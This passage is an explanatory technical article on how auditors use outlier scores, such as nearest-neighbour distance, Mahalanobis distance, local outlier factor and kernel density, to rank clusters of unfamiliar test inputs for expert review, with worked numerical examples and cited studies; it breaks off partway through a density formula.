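# Outlier scores and clusters of outlying inputs in the audit of a test set

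## What an outlier score measures and why auditors use one

An outlier score is a number that rises as an input to a machine-learning model becomes less like the model's training data. Computing it requires the input and the training data, but not the right answer for that input. Auditors use these scores to decide which part of a large test set a human expert should review first. They group similar test inputs into clusters, average the scores within each cluster, and send the clusters with the highest averages to reviewers because they expect the model to do badly on them. A model can still handle an unfamiliar input correctly, so how often it fails on such inputs has to be measured.

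### One average over many kinds of input

Developers usually sum up a model's quality in one figure, computed over a test set of inputs kept out of training. Large groups of inputs dominate this figure, so it can look good even when the model fails on a smaller, recognisable group. Suppose an English-to-Spanish translation system is tested on 10,000 sentences, of which 300 are medical. If it translates 95% of the other sentences acceptably but only 60% of the medical ones, its overall rate is still about 94%. A reviewer who picked 200 sentences at random would see about six medical ones. Two or three of those would be badly translated, but so would about ten of the other sentences, and the reviewer would probably not notice a pattern.

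Real test sets contain such gaps. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looks for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall AUROC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for pneumothorax patients who already had a chest drain, the common treatment, and 0.77 for those without one, whose untreated condition is the life-threatening form. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected the treated patients.

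More recently, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, clustered 22,281 test X-rays for a model that detects an enlarged heart. The model's accuracy was 0.87 overall and ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the fifteen clusters. Part of that spread probably comes from differences in the share of patients with an enlarged heart. The clustering used the model's own predictions, and this share ranged from 8% to 61% across clusters. The model misses more than half of the positive cases, so a change in their share alone affects its accuracy. But AUROC does not depend on that share, and it also varied, from 0.67 to 0.89.

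Both teams could measure these gaps because they had labels for the images, but such labels often don't exist. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that labelling every subclass that might matter is time-consuming or practically impossible. Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Angler*, their study of how practitioners at Apple choose which model errors to work on, that the shortage is worse in machine translation. Developers do not speak all the languages that their system covers. The usual automatic quality measures compare the system's output with a human translation, which users' own requests don't include. Human translators can judge the output, but they are expensive, and hard to find for rare language pairs. When labels are missing, an auditor can still order the inputs by an outlier score, which doesn't require them.

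### The terms and the five steps

In the translation example, the training set is the collection of English sentences, each with a Spanish translation, from which the system learned. Few of them are medical. A failure is an output that is wrong by the task's own measure, as judged against a label (a recorded right answer) or by a reviewer. In this example, a failure is a translation that a competent bilingual reader rejects. An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network uses to represent an input. Suitable networks give sentences with similar meanings vectors that are close together, so the distance between vectors can stand in for difference in content. A cluster is a set of inputs that an algorithm has grouped because their embeddings are close. A person reads the cluster and then gives it a name, such as "medical sentences".

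The procedure has five steps:

1. Embed every training sentence and every test sentence with the same network.
2. Score each test sentence by how far its vector lies from the training vectors, or by how thinly they fill the region around it.
3. Cluster the test sentences by their embeddings.
4. Average the outlier scores within each cluster, and rank the clusters by the result.
5. Review the top clusters: human experts read a number of translations from each and record the failures.

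In the example, the 300 medical sentences might form one cluster and rank near the top. A cluster of football results might also rank near the top if the training set had few of them. But football results are mostly names and numbers, which barely change in Spanish, so the reviewers might find nothing wrong with the translations. The first four steps don't distinguish the two clusters, because only the fifth provides evidence of failure.

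Auditors work with clusters because a single bad output is hard to interpret. The practitioners whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether an error was a one-off or a systematic problem, so they collected similar inputs and tested the model on those. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) similarly defines a systematic failure as consistent underperformance on a coherent subset of the data. Scoring can come before or after clustering. Angler, the tool that Robertson and colleagues built, first takes 50,000 of the least familiar sentences from users' requests and then sorts them into topics. Robertson and colleagues mention doctors' phrases as an example of language that a training set may cover thinly, but they did not measure how well the system translated them.

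The procedure assumes that a model does worse where its training data are thin. One Apple engineer told Robertson and colleagues that, where coverage was missing, "we don't expect the [model] performance to be that great". A system with only ten training sentences about dialysis, for example, has had few chances to correct its mistakes with dialysis vocabulary. But a model can still do well on unfamiliar inputs if they follow the same rules as the familiar ones, and it can do badly on a hard task despite plentiful data. Both exceptions appear in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022), where a distance score was overly cautious in most experiments and also missed badly outlined lesions in scans from the training distribution.

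### Outliers and four things that resemble them

An input can be unusual or troublesome in several ways that are easy to confuse. Each can occur alone or with others, as the made-up sentences in the table illustrate.

| Kind of input | What makes it one | A sentence that is this and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Little of the training set lies near it | A sentence about a rare metabolic disease, from the same leaflets as the training sentences, which the system translates with high confidence |
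| Out-of-distribution | It comes from a different source than the training data | "Take two tablets a day", from a telephone helpline; the training leaflets contain the same sentence many times |
| Low-confidence | The model spreads its probability over several outputs | "The tablets are for my mother", a common sort of sentence that needs the preposition *para*; the system gives *por* almost the same probability |
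| Ambiguous | More than one answer is right | "The doctor is here", where the doctor may be a man or a woman; the system puts nearly all its probability on the masculine form |
| Mislabelled | The recorded answer is wrong | "Take one tablet", with a reference translation that tells the patient to take two |

None of the five is necessarily a failure. The model may get the sentence about the rare disease right, and also the one about the tablets for the mother if *para* still scores slightly higher than the alternatives.

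Calling an input "out-of-distribution" means that it came from a different source than the training data, which an outlier score can only estimate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may simply come from a low-density region of the training distribution. They also show that a score can miss inputs from a different source. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs. A standard distance score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had not learned the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. Even with a better embedding, the probability that an input came from elsewhere depends on how common such inputs are elsewhere as well as on how rare they are in the training data,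 and an auditor who has only the training data cannot know how common they are elsewhere.

The word "outlier" can mislead here because it is also used in data mining, where outlier detection compares each observation with the majority of the same collection (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*). An audit instead compares test inputs with a reference set, normally the training set. If a hospital supplied a test set containing only medical sentences, every sentence might have a high outlier score even though none stood out from the rest.

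Confidence is a property of the model's output, and it can be high on inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used one confidence measure for two related problems, detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It worked fairly well, since both kinds of input tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified ones. But a confidence value could be badly misleading by itself. Their handwritten-digit classifier identified random noise as some digit with an average predicted probability of 91%.

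Ambiguity can lower a model's confidence even when the input is familiar. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show several objects that could each be given a label. Li and colleagues found that models were markedly less certain about these pictures than about others in the collection, and that confidence-based scores could hardly tell them from pictures of new classes (an AUROC of around 0.6). *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes an experiment in which the familiar data included ambiguous digits and the unfamiliar data were pictures of clothing. The spread of the model's probabilities was a suitable measure of ambiguity, but it separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of only about 0.84. The paper recommends measuring unfamiliarity by the density of the training data in the embedding space, provided that the network meets certain conditions.

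Finally, a wrong label is an error in the record, and it can occur on a perfectly ordinary input. An outlier score doesn't use labels, so it can't detect this kind of error. Methods that do use labels can mistake a correct but unusual value for an error. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a check for databases of material properties in which a model predicts each recorded value from the other records, and a large gap between the two marks the value as suspect. A truly exceptional material produces the same large gap as a typing error. In an audit, wrong labels cause mistakes during review, because a reviewer who trusts a wrong reference translation will count a correct translation as a failure.

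### Changed appearance and new classes

Test data from a different source can differ from the training data in two ways. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the input *X* changes but the set of possible labels stays the same. Yang and colleagues give changes of style as an example, and Li and colleagues give the move from handwritten to typewritten characters. Another example is a vision system used on familiar objects at night. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, so the distributions of both the label *Y* and the input *X* change. This happens when a vision system is shown a bicycle for the first time. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes.

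The distinction matters to an auditor because new classes and covariate shift carry different odds of failure. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot name a class outside the list, so it fails on every input from a new class if the task is to name the class. If a photograph shows a listed class but was taken at night, the right label is still available, and the classifier may well choose it. Yang and colleagues regard detecting covariate shift as controversial because developers generally want their models to cope with it, and they report that most work on out-of-distribution inputs concentrates on new classes. An auditor cannot tell from a high outlier score alone which form is present. Translation has no fixed list of classes, so the distinction applies only loosely. The nearest thing to a new class would be a drug name coined after training, and the system may still get it right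 by copying it unchanged.

### Five measures of being well represented

How unfamiliar an input is also depends on the chosen measure. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, deliberately left "well represented" undefined and compared five measures of it on four image collections:

- the size of the smallest alteration to the image that makes a classifier change its answer;
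- how much a model's output on the image shifts after further training on other data;
- how closely models of various sizes, trained on different subsets, agree about the image;
- the average confidence of such a group of models;
- how much privacy protection a model can have and still classify the image correctly (the protection adds noise in training, which hides the influence of rare examples).

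Overall, the five rankings correlated strongly. They also matched human judgement to some degree. When asked for the worst example of a class, 400 raters, who made over 100,000 assessments, mostly chose poorly represented images. These results are decent evidence that the measures capture a common, real property.

The measures still disagree widely for some kinds of image. Models classified the handwritten digit 1 with very high confidence, but a small alteration could change their answer, so these digits are typical by one measure and marginal by another. Carlini and colleagues also found that some pictures labelled "shirt" in a clothing collection looked like dresses or shorts. These pictures ranked in the top quarter for agreement and confidence but in the bottom half on the other measures, apparently because the models had memorised them as exceptions.

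None of the five measures is a distance or density score like those the audit procedure uses, so their strong correlation with each other does not show that such a score would rank images similarly. Several depend on how a model behaves on the image, and the privacy measure also requires the correct label, so they mix difficulty with rarity. The choice of measure can affect which images a reviewer sees. Every 1 with serifs in the digit training set ranked in the worst-represented quarter on the privacy measure but in the better-represented half on some others. An auditor who sorted by confidence might never have looked at these digits, which sorting by privacy would have sent to review.

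## Scores based on distance to the training data

The most direct outlier score is the distance from a test input to its nearest neighbours in the training set. Auditors measure this distance between embeddings, so the score depends on both the formula and the network that produces the embeddings.

### The k-nearest-neighbour distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Their procedure runs as follows:

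1. Pass every training image through the network and store its embedding from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output.
2. Divide each embedding by its own length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Embed the test image and divide its vector by its length too.
4. Compute the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the test vector to every training vector, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
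5. Take the k-th distance in the list as the outlier score.
6. Set a threshold that a high share of familiar inputs, typically 95%, stay below, and flag any test image above it.

This example uses embeddings with two coordinates, although real ones have hundreds or thousands. Suppose a test sentence has the embedding (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Three training sentences have the embeddings (8, 6), (0, 2) and (5, 0), which become (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0) after the same step. Their distances from the test sentence are 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89, so with k = 2 the outlier score is 0.63. Without the division by length, the distances would be 5.4, 3.6 and 4.5, and the sentence at (0, 2) would be the nearest, although (8, 6) points in a much more similar direction.

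Dividing each embedding by its length makes the score much better at detecting unfamiliar images. Sun and colleagues observed that familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so two familiar images can be far apart merely because their vectors are long. They measured the effect with the standard test for such scores, which mixes familiar images with images from other collections. The threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar images, and the result is the share of the other images that it also accepts. Papers call this share the false positive rate because "familiar" counts as the positive answer, but "miss rate" is a plainer name. On ImageNet, the miss rate was about 38% with normalised embeddings and close to 99% without normalisation.

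A low miss rate shows that a score can pick out images from another source, but not that the classifier fails on them. In the ImageNet experiments, the other collections contained only categories that ImageNet lacks, so the results provide little evidence about familiar classes in an unfamiliar style.

An audit that only ranks clusters does not need the threshold, but the threshold gives the scores a scale. With it, an auditor can say that a cluster's average score exceeds the distance within which 95% of familiar inputs fall. Held-out inputs from the same source as the training data are safer for finding that distance than the training inputs themselves, because the network may have fitted those unusually closely. An auditor who uses training inputs anyway must leave each one out of its own list of neighbours, where it would otherwise appear at distance zero.

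### The choice of k and the cost of search

The value of k determines how many similar training inputs a test input needs to get a low outlier score. The translation system has only ten training sentences about dialysis. With k = 5, a new dialysis sentence may get a low score because five of the ten lie close to it. With k = 50, the fiftieth neighbour has to come from some other subject, so the score rises. If k is very small, one stray training example can give a test input a low score. Repeated sentences make this worse, because fifty copies of one sentence count as fifty neighbours.

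Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000. Their validation procedure selected 50 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For ImageNet, with about 1,000 training images per class, it selected 1,000. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet images, the best k fell to 10, in proportion to the size of the reference set.

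*Back to the Basics* (Kuan and Mueller, 2022) uses the average distance to the k nearest neighbours as the score. As k rose from 5 to 100, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from the CIFAR-100 training data stayed at about 0.96 with a Swin Transformer, a fairly recent kind of image network, but fell from 0.81 to 0.77 with ResNet-50, an older network. An auditor usually has no labelled outliers for choosing k, but can compute the ranking at several values and check whether the same clusters stay near the top.

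Searching for neighbours takes more computation than reading a confidence score from the model's output. ImageNet has about a million training images, and ResNet-50 turns each one into a vector of 2,048 numbers, so an exact search needs roughly two billion multiplications per test image. The stored vectors take up about eight gigabytes. Even so, Sun and colleagues measured about 10.3 milliseconds per image with the full search, compared with 7.0 for a confidence score. At that rate, the search would add about half a minute to an audit of 10,000 images. Libraries for approximate search can handle much larger reference sets.

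Sun and colleagues also found that they could discard 99% of the training images and, with one of their networks, the miss rate rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. But an audit is meant to examine small groups of inputs, and discarding training data can distort their scores without changing the average much. A random 1% sample has about a 90% chance of containing none of the ten dialysis sentences, and any test sentence close to them would then look less familiar than it is.

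### Cleanlab's score, where low means unusual

Cleanlab's *outlier* module, part of an open-source library for finding problems in data sets, also averages the distances to the nearest neighbours. It uses ten neighbours by default. For embeddings with more than three dimensions it measures cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It then converts the average distance *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

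score = exp(−*x* · *t*)

The setting *t* defaults to 1. An input that coincides with all its neighbours has *x* = 0 and scores 1. An average distance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.90, and 0.7 gives 0.50. If the scores crowd near 1, a larger *t* spreads them out without changing the order of the inputs.

On Cleanlab's scale, a low score marks an outlier. An auditor who sorts these scores from high to low, as they would distances, sends reviewers the most ordinary inputs. Sun and colleagues' published formula can cause the same mistake because it negates the distance, so higher values mean more familiar inputs.

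The exponential preserves the order of single inputs, but it can also change the order of clusters when their scores are averaged. Suppose both inputs in one cluster have an average neighbour distance of 0.30, while the two in another have distances of 0.05 and 0.56. The second cluster is slightly farther away on average (0.305), but it looks more familiar because its mean Cleanlab score is 0.76, against 0.74 for the first. An auditor can avoid this by averaging the distances instead of the scores.

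Sun and colleagues found that the k-th distance and the average of the k nearest distances perform similarly on ImageNet. They preferred the k-th distance because it has a clearer theoretical interpretation.

A Cleanlab tutorial uses the score with a training set of 5,000 animal photographs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 test photographs that also include aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries. Test images are flagged if they score below the 5th percentile of the training images' scores. Of the 15 flagged images closest to this threshold, most showed vehicles, but a few showed odd-looking animals. The tutorial counts those animals as mistakes because it is meant to find images from new classes, but in an audit they are legitimate outliers.

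### The Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. Training data usually vary more in some directions than in others, and a step of a given length is more unusual in a direction where they hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let **z** be the test input's embedding, **μ** the mean of the training embeddings, and **Σ** their covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The distance is

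*d*(**z**) = √[(**z** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**)]

Suppose the training embeddings have mean (0, 0), variance 9 along the horizontal axis, variance 1 along the vertical axis and no correlation. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at Euclidean distance 3 from the mean. In the Mahalanobis formula, the inverse covariance matrix divides the squared horizontal distance by 9 and the squared vertical distance by 1. The first point is therefore at distance √(9/9) = 1 and the second at √(9/1) = 3. Each distance is the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean.

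Many papers leave out the square root, which would give 1 and 9 in this example. This doesn't change the ranking of individual inputs, but it gives a group's most extreme members more weight in its average.

One mean for the whole training set can be misleading if the data fall into separate classes. For example, the embeddings might have a single coordinate, with half the training inputs in a class centred at −10 and half in a class centred at +10, each class with variance 1. The overall mean is 0, so a test input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, although no training input lies near it. It is 10 standard deviations from the mean of either class.

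Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They estimate the covariance from how the training inputs deviate from their class means. An input's score depends on its distance to the nearest class mean. The method requires class labels for the training data but not for the test data.

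Lee and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. When the threshold accepted 95% of the familiar images, the score caught 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence measure. They raised the 54.5% to 96.4% by slightly altering each image to make it look more familiar and by combining scores from several layers.

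The method assumes that the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues argue for this by noting that a Gaussian model with a shared covariance gives class probabilities of the same form as a standard classifier's output layer. But other distributions can produce that form too, so the argument shows only that the assumption is possible. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on a classifier's embeddings, and the test rejected the Gaussian shape for each class.

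### Normalisation and the dispute over which distance works best

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the trouble with the Mahalanobis score to the lengths of the embeddings. In one of their networks, a SwinV2 with high accuracy on ImageNet, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, than they would under the Gaussian model. The score largely followed length, so images with short embeddings got low outlier scores whether or not they were familiar. This also explains why the score missed some artificial images. A plain black or single-coloured picture produces little activity in the network, so its embedding is short and its outlier score is low.

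Their correction, which Sun and colleagues had already used for nearest neighbours, is to divide every training embedding by its length before estimating the means and the covariance matrix, and to divide each test embedding by its length before scoring it. On NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar photographs from which its makers had removed ImageNet classes, this lowered the SwinV2 network's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. In tests with 17 kinds of artificial image, the old score had a miss rate of at least 10% on ten kinds, while the normalised score stayed below 10% on all 17.

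Müller and Hein repeated the comparison with 44 networks and five collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the average miss rates, in per cent, for a few of the networks and for all 44.

| Network | k-nearest-neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on a larger image collection | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
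| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ViT-L16, trained with a recipe called "augreg" | 50.6 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| Average of all 44 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis score in 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions used the augreg recipe, a combination of image alterations and training constraints, and their embeddings already had regular lengths. Most of the five collections contain some images of ImageNet classes. Accepting these images is correct but counts as a miss, so the miss rates are somewhat too high for every method.

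These results contradict the earlier ranking. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues found that the average miss rate was 54.7% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. On Müller and Hein's ordinary ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance did better even without normalisation. The two teams used different versions of the network and different sets of unfamiliar images, and either difference could change the ranking. Kuan and Mueller, of Cleanlab, found that the average neighbour distance was generally the best choice with a Swin Transformer. With ResNet-50, though, the Mahalanobis distance was clearly better at telling digits from the clothing pictures the network was trained on (an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.945).

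For an image classifier with many labelled classes, the 44-network comparison is the broadest evidence, and it favours the normalised Mahalanobis distance. It doesn't settle which distance to use for a translation system, which has no classes to compute means for. An auditor could use one overall mean or cluster the training sentences first, but the nearest-neighbour distance requires neither.

### Regions of unequal density

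Both kinds of distance can be unreliable when some regions of the training data are much denser than others. In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) measured the radius around the centre of each CIFAR-10 class that contained 95% of its training images. The largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest. A distance that is normal in the widest class would therefore be extreme in the narrowest. The class-wise Mahalanobis score does not account for this difference because it uses the same covariance matrix for every class.

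The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares how densely points are packed around an input with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduces the score with a picture of 400 loosely scattered points, 100 tightly packed points and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the tight group, at a distance smaller than the normal gap between neighbours in the loose group. No single distance limit can therefore flag it without also flagging ordinary points in the loose group.

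For an audit, the calculation starts with the k nearest training inputs to the test input *p*. For each such neighbour *o*, let k-distance(*o*) be the distance from *o* to its own k-th neighbour. Breunig and colleagues then define the reachability distance as

reach(*p*, *o*) = max{k-distance(*o*), *d*(*p*, *o*)}

The reachability distance from *p* to *o* is the actual distance between them unless *p* is very close to *o*, in which case the k-distance of *o* is used instead, to smooth out small random differences. The local density of *p* is one divided by the average reachability distance from *p* to its k neighbours. The local outlier factor (LOF) of *p* is the average, over those neighbours, of the neighbour's local density divided by that of *p*. A value near 1 means that the input is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a larger value means that it is more isolated.

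Suppose the neighbours of one input have an average reachability distance of 0.1, which makes their local density 10. The input lies 0.5 away from them, so its density is 2 and its LOF is 10/2 = 5. A second input lies in a sparse region where it and all its neighbours have an average reachability distance of 1.0, so its LOF is 1. The k-nearest-neighbour score would rank the second input above the first.

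An auditor does not always want that reversal. If the training set covers an entire subject thinly, a test input from the subject may be no more isolated than its neighbours, and its LOF will then be close to 1 even though its plain neighbour distance is large. LOF is therefore better suited to finding an odd sentence within a well-covered subject than to finding a poorly covered subject. Duplicates can also cause a problem, because a training sentence with at least k exact copies has infinite local density. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different positions.

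In the one direct comparison, by Sun and colleagues, LOF had a miss rate of 40.1%, against 11.1% for the k-nearest-neighbour distance with the same CIFAR-10 embeddings. The test used images from entirely different collections, which should suit a measure of overall distance, so it does not show how well LOF finds odd inputs within a familiar subject.

### The audited model's own layers

Every distance score gives the same value to two inputs with the same embedding, so no score can reflect a difference that the embedding leaves out. The auditor therefore has to choose whether to take embeddings from the audited model or another network and, if using the audited model, which layer to take them from.

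Vectors from the model's own layers are useful for measuring distance because the model's answer depends on those layers. If the model represents doctors' phrases quite differently from everything else, their vectors will be far from the rest. When two inputs have nearly the same vector in the last layer, the model will normally treat them alike, even if a human reader considers them different.

A classifier's last layer can lose the feature that makes an input new. The network computes a total for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last embedding, and training adjusts the network to raise the right class's total relative to the others. Nothing in this process preserves a feature that doesn't help with that. For example, a network that only has to tell cats from lorries could use a single number that is high for fur and low for metal. A dog would get the same number as a cat,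 so its distance to the nearest training cat would be almost zero. This explains why the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment got ordinary outlier scores.

Earlier layers may still contain the missing feature. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at successive stages of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The early stages often separated unfamiliar images better than the last one did, for example with scenes from the LSUN collection. Sun and colleagues compared a network's penultimate layer to an extra stage that came after it and was used only in training. The penultimate layer worked better on every unfamiliar collection they tested, and they think it probably retained more information.

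A classifier's predicted probabilities carry less information about an input than its embeddings do. When Kuan and Mueller used a ResNet-50 trained on clothing pictures to detect handwritten digits, the highest class probability gave an AUROC of 0.74, and distances between embeddings gave 0.95. Adding the predicted probabilities to the embeddings hardly changed the results, since the network computes those probabilities from the embeddings.

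Early layers of image networks respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, so a score based on them may flag a photograph for an odd colour cast that has no effect on the network's answer. Lee and colleagues combined the scores from different layers, using weights fitted on validation samples. An auditor who doesn't know in advance what the outliers look like has less information for setting these weights.

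The distances also depend on how the network was trained. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that training with class labels separated the classes well in the embedding space, while a method that learned without labels left them overlapping. Better separation did not always lead to better detection. A contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together, did very well with CIFAR-10 as the training data, but ordinary training with cosine similarity did better with CIFAR-100.

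### Embeddings from another network

An off-the-shelf embedding comes from a network trained on a broad collection of images or text, so it can capture differences that the audited model does not. In Cleanlab's tutorial, the reference set contained only animals, but the ResNet-50 that embedded the pictures had already been trained on a large collection of other images, and it gave vehicles very different vectors from animals. A network trained only to tell the animals apart would have been less likely to separate vehicles from them.

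The same breadth means that the embedding may reflect irrelevant features of the input. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification*, point out that programs with different security flaws can share most of their text and differ only in a few decisive statements. A general embedding may therefore place two such programs close together. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained a network to select the statements relevant to the flaw, then computed a Mahalanobis score from the resulting embeddings. They report that this method detected new kinds of flaw better than existing methods did.

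Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, found a similar problem with prompts for language models. They predicted which of several models would give the best answer for its cost from the models' results on the 100 most similar earlier prompts. With an embedding trained to put texts of similar meaning together, this worked well for familiar kinds of task. When they held out an entire kind of task, most of the similar prompts came from one other kind with a similar topic or prompt format, and the models' results on those prompts were a poor basis for prediction. On the RouterBench benchmark, the method then scored 0.6615 on a measure that combines answer quality and cost, while always using the best single model scored 0.6618.

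Torti and colleagues then took embeddings from a middle-to-late layer of a language model, and the score rose to 0.7007. The new neighbours required the same answer format much more often, although this did not fully explain the gain. The experiment was about choosing models, not outlier scores, and the embeddings came from a separate language model rather than the models being compared. But it shows that closeness in meaning can be a bad guide to how well a model will perform, which is what an auditor hopes to learn from the distances.

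Both kinds of embedding can miss unusual inputs, so an auditor with access to the model's layers can compute the score in each and examine the inputs that look unusual in only one. An input that is unusual only in the off-the-shelf embedding may differ from the training data in a way that the model's own embedding doesn't capture. The difference could be harmless, as with a new typeface in a scanned letter, or lead to a mistake, as with the dog.

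### Why distances lose contrast in many dimensions

Distances are also harder to use with long embeddings, because they become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the *d* coordinates of an embedding are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The squared distance between two random inputs then has a mean of 2*d* and a standard deviation of √(8*d*). In two dimensions, the mean and standard deviation are both 4, so some pairs are much closer than others. In 1,024 dimensions, the size of the SwinV2 embeddings, the mean is 2,048 and the standard deviation is only about 91, so nearly all pairs are almost equally far apart.

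If a new feature shifts a test input by three standard deviations along one coordinate, the input's average squared distance from the training inputs grows by 9. In two dimensions this more than triples the average squared distance, but in 1,024 dimensions it adds less than half a per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Müller and Hein prove a related result, that the squared length of a Gaussian embedding stays close to the sum of its coordinates' variances plus the squared length of its mean.

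The problem is smaller for real embeddings than in this calculation, because their coordinates are usually correlated. If almost all the variation is spread equally over 20 directions, distances behave roughly as they would in 20 dimensions, however many coordinates the vector has. The standard deviation of the squared distance is then about 32% of its average, instead of 4%. This may be why Sun and colleagues got useful results from nearest neighbours in 2,048 dimensions.

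The Mahalanobis distance lacks that advantage because it rescales every direction to the same variance, so directions in which the training data barely vary count as much as the main ones. This helps if the new feature appears in one of those minor directions, but hurts if they contain mostly noise. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues warn that the Mahalanobis distance works less well as dimensions are added, and note that many consider cosine similarity better suited to long vectors. However, the normalised Mahalanobis distance did best in Müller and Hein's comparison, so this weakness does not necessarily prevent it from outperforming other scores.

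Before relying on a ranking, an auditor can check for lost contrast by scoring some held-out familiar inputs and a few plainly foreign ones, such as football reports for a system trained on medical leaflets. If the two sets of distances largely overlap, a different layer or embedding is more likely to help than a different distance formula.

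## Scores based on density, and scores tied to the predicted class

An auditor can estimate how densely the training inputs fill the region around a test input, instead of measuring its distance to them. The log of the estimated density is a familiarity score. Unlike a distance, it is lowest for outliers, so multiplying it by −1 turns it into an outlier score.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation puts a small hump, the kernel, on every training point and averages the heights of these humps at the test point. For a Gaussian kernel and training points *x*₁ to *x*ₙ on a line, the estimate is

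*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ exp[−(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² / (2*h*²)] / (*h*√(2π))

where *h*, the bandwidth, is the width of each hump.

Suppose the training points are 0, 1 and 2 and the bandwidth is 1. At the test point 1, the three humps have heights of 0.242, 0.399 and 0.242. Their average is 0.294, and its natural log is −1.22. At the test point 5, the heights are 0.0000015, 0.00013 and 0.0044, their average is 0.0015, and its log is −6.49. The point 5 is therefore the outlier. Almost all of its density comes from the training point at 2, because the humps fall off steeply.

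Changing the bandwidth can reverse the ranking of two test points. If we add a stray training point at 8, we can compare a test point at 3.5, just outside the main group, with one at 8. With a bandwidth of 0.3, their log densities are −13.6 and −1.1, so the point at 3.5 is more outlying. With a bandwidth of 2, they are −2.6 and −3.0, so the point at 8 is more outlying. A narrow kernel has the same weakness as a very small k in the nearest-neighbour score, since one odd training example can make a test input near it look typical.

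Scott's rule, a common default, sets the bandwidth to the spread of the data times *n*^(−1/(*d*+4)), where *d* is the number of dimensions. In the three-point example, the bandwidth is 0.80. With 10,000 training points in 50 dimensions, it is still 0.84 times the spread. The humps are then almost as wide as the whole training set in each direction, so small gaps in coverage tend to disappear.

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a made-up distribution to show that no single kernel width suits every outlier. The distribution has a large hump of familiar data around 10 and a small hump of outliers around 50. They blurred it with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, which has the same effect as widening a kernel, and measured the slope of the log density. The small hump stood out only when the noise had a width of 20, but that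 much noise made points just outside the large hump hard to tell from points inside it, so they combine several widths. As with k, an auditor can check whether the ranking changes at half and double the chosen bandwidth.

### Turning a neighbour distance into a density

A kernel estimate fixes the width of the neighbourhood and measures how much training data falls inside it. The k-nearest-neighbour method fixes the amount of data and measures how wide the neighbourhood has to be. If the k-th nearest of *n* training points lies at distance *r* from the test point, the density is roughly

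*p*(*x*) ≈ *k* / (*n* · *V* · *r*ᵈ)

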